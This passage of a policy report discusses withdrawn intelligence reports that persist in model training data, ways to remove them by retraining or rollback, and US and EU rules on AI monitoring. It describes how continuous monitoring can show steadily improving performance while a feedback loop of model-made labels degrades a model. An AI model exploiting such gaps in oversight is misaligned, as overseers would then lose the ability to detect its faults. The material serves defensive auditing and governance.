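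The official reasons were breaches of tradecraft standards and a lack of political independence. The announcement identified no judgement that later events had disproved. Ratcliffe presented the decision as a defence of objectivity, but critics accuse the administration of politicising intelligence. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) describes a campaign of firings and clearance revocations that is teaching intelligence staff to stay silent. Outsiders can't settle the dispute over the 19 products, because the CIA published only three of them.

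How developers should treat withdrawn reports depends on why they were withdrawn. If developers treated the three published reports as examples of bad analysis, a model might learn to avoid the subjects instead of the faults. The service should therefore record who ordered each withdrawal and whether the report was false, poorly supported or withdrawn for some other reason. It should also keep the original where auditors can read it, so that they can check for politically motivated withdrawals.

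Next, the team needs to find the copies. One of the three reports dates from January 2015, so other documents had 11 years to cite it. If three later reports repeat a claim, and three more repeat each of those, the team has 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 reports to check after three steps. It also needs to know which models trained on any of these reports, which it can look up only if it saved a list of each model's training files.

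| Action | What it achieves | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the report and its copies from search tools | Stops new answers from citing them | The model may repeat what it learned in training |
| Go back to the last model trained before the report appeared | Removes what later training added | Also removes everything true that the model has learned since |
| Retrain that older model on corrected data | Removes the error and keeps other new knowledge | Takes longer, and misses any copy the team didn't find |

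Afterwards the team should test whether the correction worked. Suppose it asks each model the same 50 questions that depend on the withdrawn claim. The faulty model states the claim in 30 answers, the corrected one in 4, and an older model that was never trained on the report in 3. The correction has then worked about as well as the team could expect, because even a model that was never trained on the claim sometimes produces it.

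US law is poorly suited to this problem. Feldman's *The Collection Fallacy* (2026) explains that the rules on how long agencies may keep information about Americans assume separate records that someone can find and delete, which a model's weights don't contain. Interim guidance from ODNI in November 2024 nevertheless applies the rules on retention and querying when an agency trains a model on this information. Feldman argues that agencies can't comply in any coherent way and will instead buy commercial models they can't inspect. The objection holds for a finished model, since nobody can reliably remove one report from it. But an agency that keeps its training files and older models can retrain without the report, though retraining costs money.

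### What official rules require

The closest US requirement is section 3334m of Title 50 of the US Code, which GovInfo publishes. It gave the Director of National Intelligence a year from 22 December 2023 to set policies on AI. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 50 War and National Defense*, the policies must cover continuous monitoring, when to retrain or retire a model, and how to document synthetic training data. The law also requires minimum guidelines for tracking which other systems are affected when an agency retrains or retires a model. These guidelines cover part of the map of paths, but they don't require anyone to trace outputs back into the training data.

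A December 2025 law added a requirement to track the performance of AI systems, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025). Tracking won't reveal a feedback loop if an agency measures performance against labels that its own model influenced. ODNI's data directive, *ICD 504*, is meant to make intelligence data consistently usable and easy to exchange, but data can meet both goals and still contain false labels.

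The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". It calls for testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. It also ordered a new governance policy within 90 days (early September) and standard test methods within 120 days (early October). No public version of the governance policy appears to exist.

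The memorandum doesn't mention feedback loops, the origin of labels, reference sets or the withdrawal of errors. It orders agencies to start exchanging data and models with each other. That could give a small agency more verified cases, but it could also spread one agency's model-made labels to the others unless those labels stay marked as model-made. The campaign group EPIC objects, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, that the new memorandum has no equivalent to the minimum risk-management practices set by the old framework. The missing policy may fill some of that gap.

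Agencies may also be able to waive their own rules. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's updated policy lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including bans on particular uses.

Among allies, the EU's AI Act deals with the problem most directly. It requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence later inputs. But it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Joint security guidance on AI agents from the NSA, Canada's cyber security centre and other agencies recommends gradual deployment, rigorous monitoring and human oversight, but organisations don't have to follow it.

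Neither the memorandum nor the listed requirements of section 3334m call for random audits, a frozen reference set or a comparison model. An agency could therefore monitor its model continuously, document its synthetic data and report steadily improving performance while a feedback loop made the model worse.

### What a small team should do first

A small team should start with the work it can't do later. It can map the paths at any time, but it can't recover a deleted model or find out years afterwards whether an analyst had seen the model's answer. These estimates are rough and assume the team can check a case in half an hour.

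| Priority | Step | Person-days in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Log outputs, mark new labels and keep model-made labels out of tests | 10 |
| 2 | Save every model and its training files | 2 |
| 3 | Carry out two random audits of 400 cases | 50 |
| 4 | Map the paths and trace 200 outputs | 7 |
| 5 | Set expiry dates on records that support the gravest decisions | 5 |
| 6 | Train a comparison model and check 100 disagreements | 11 |
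| 7 | Screen outside text with a detector | 5 |

The total is 90 days, or about two fifths of a full-time job, and the audits take more than half of that time. If each check meant searching a ship, the audits would cost far more, and the team would need help from inspectors. Smaller audits save money but detect less. With 100 cases in each, a fall from 88 to 81 per cent would be only 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. A team that can check only 100 cases would learn more about the effect of its model-made labels by choosing cases where its model and a comparison model disagree.

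The team should also decide in advance what will make it act. For example, it might stop retraining if audit accuracy falls by 5 points, and return to the previous model if that model does better on the same cases. A team that can't run any checks should stop retraining on model-made labels, because it couldn't tell whether the labels were making the model worse.
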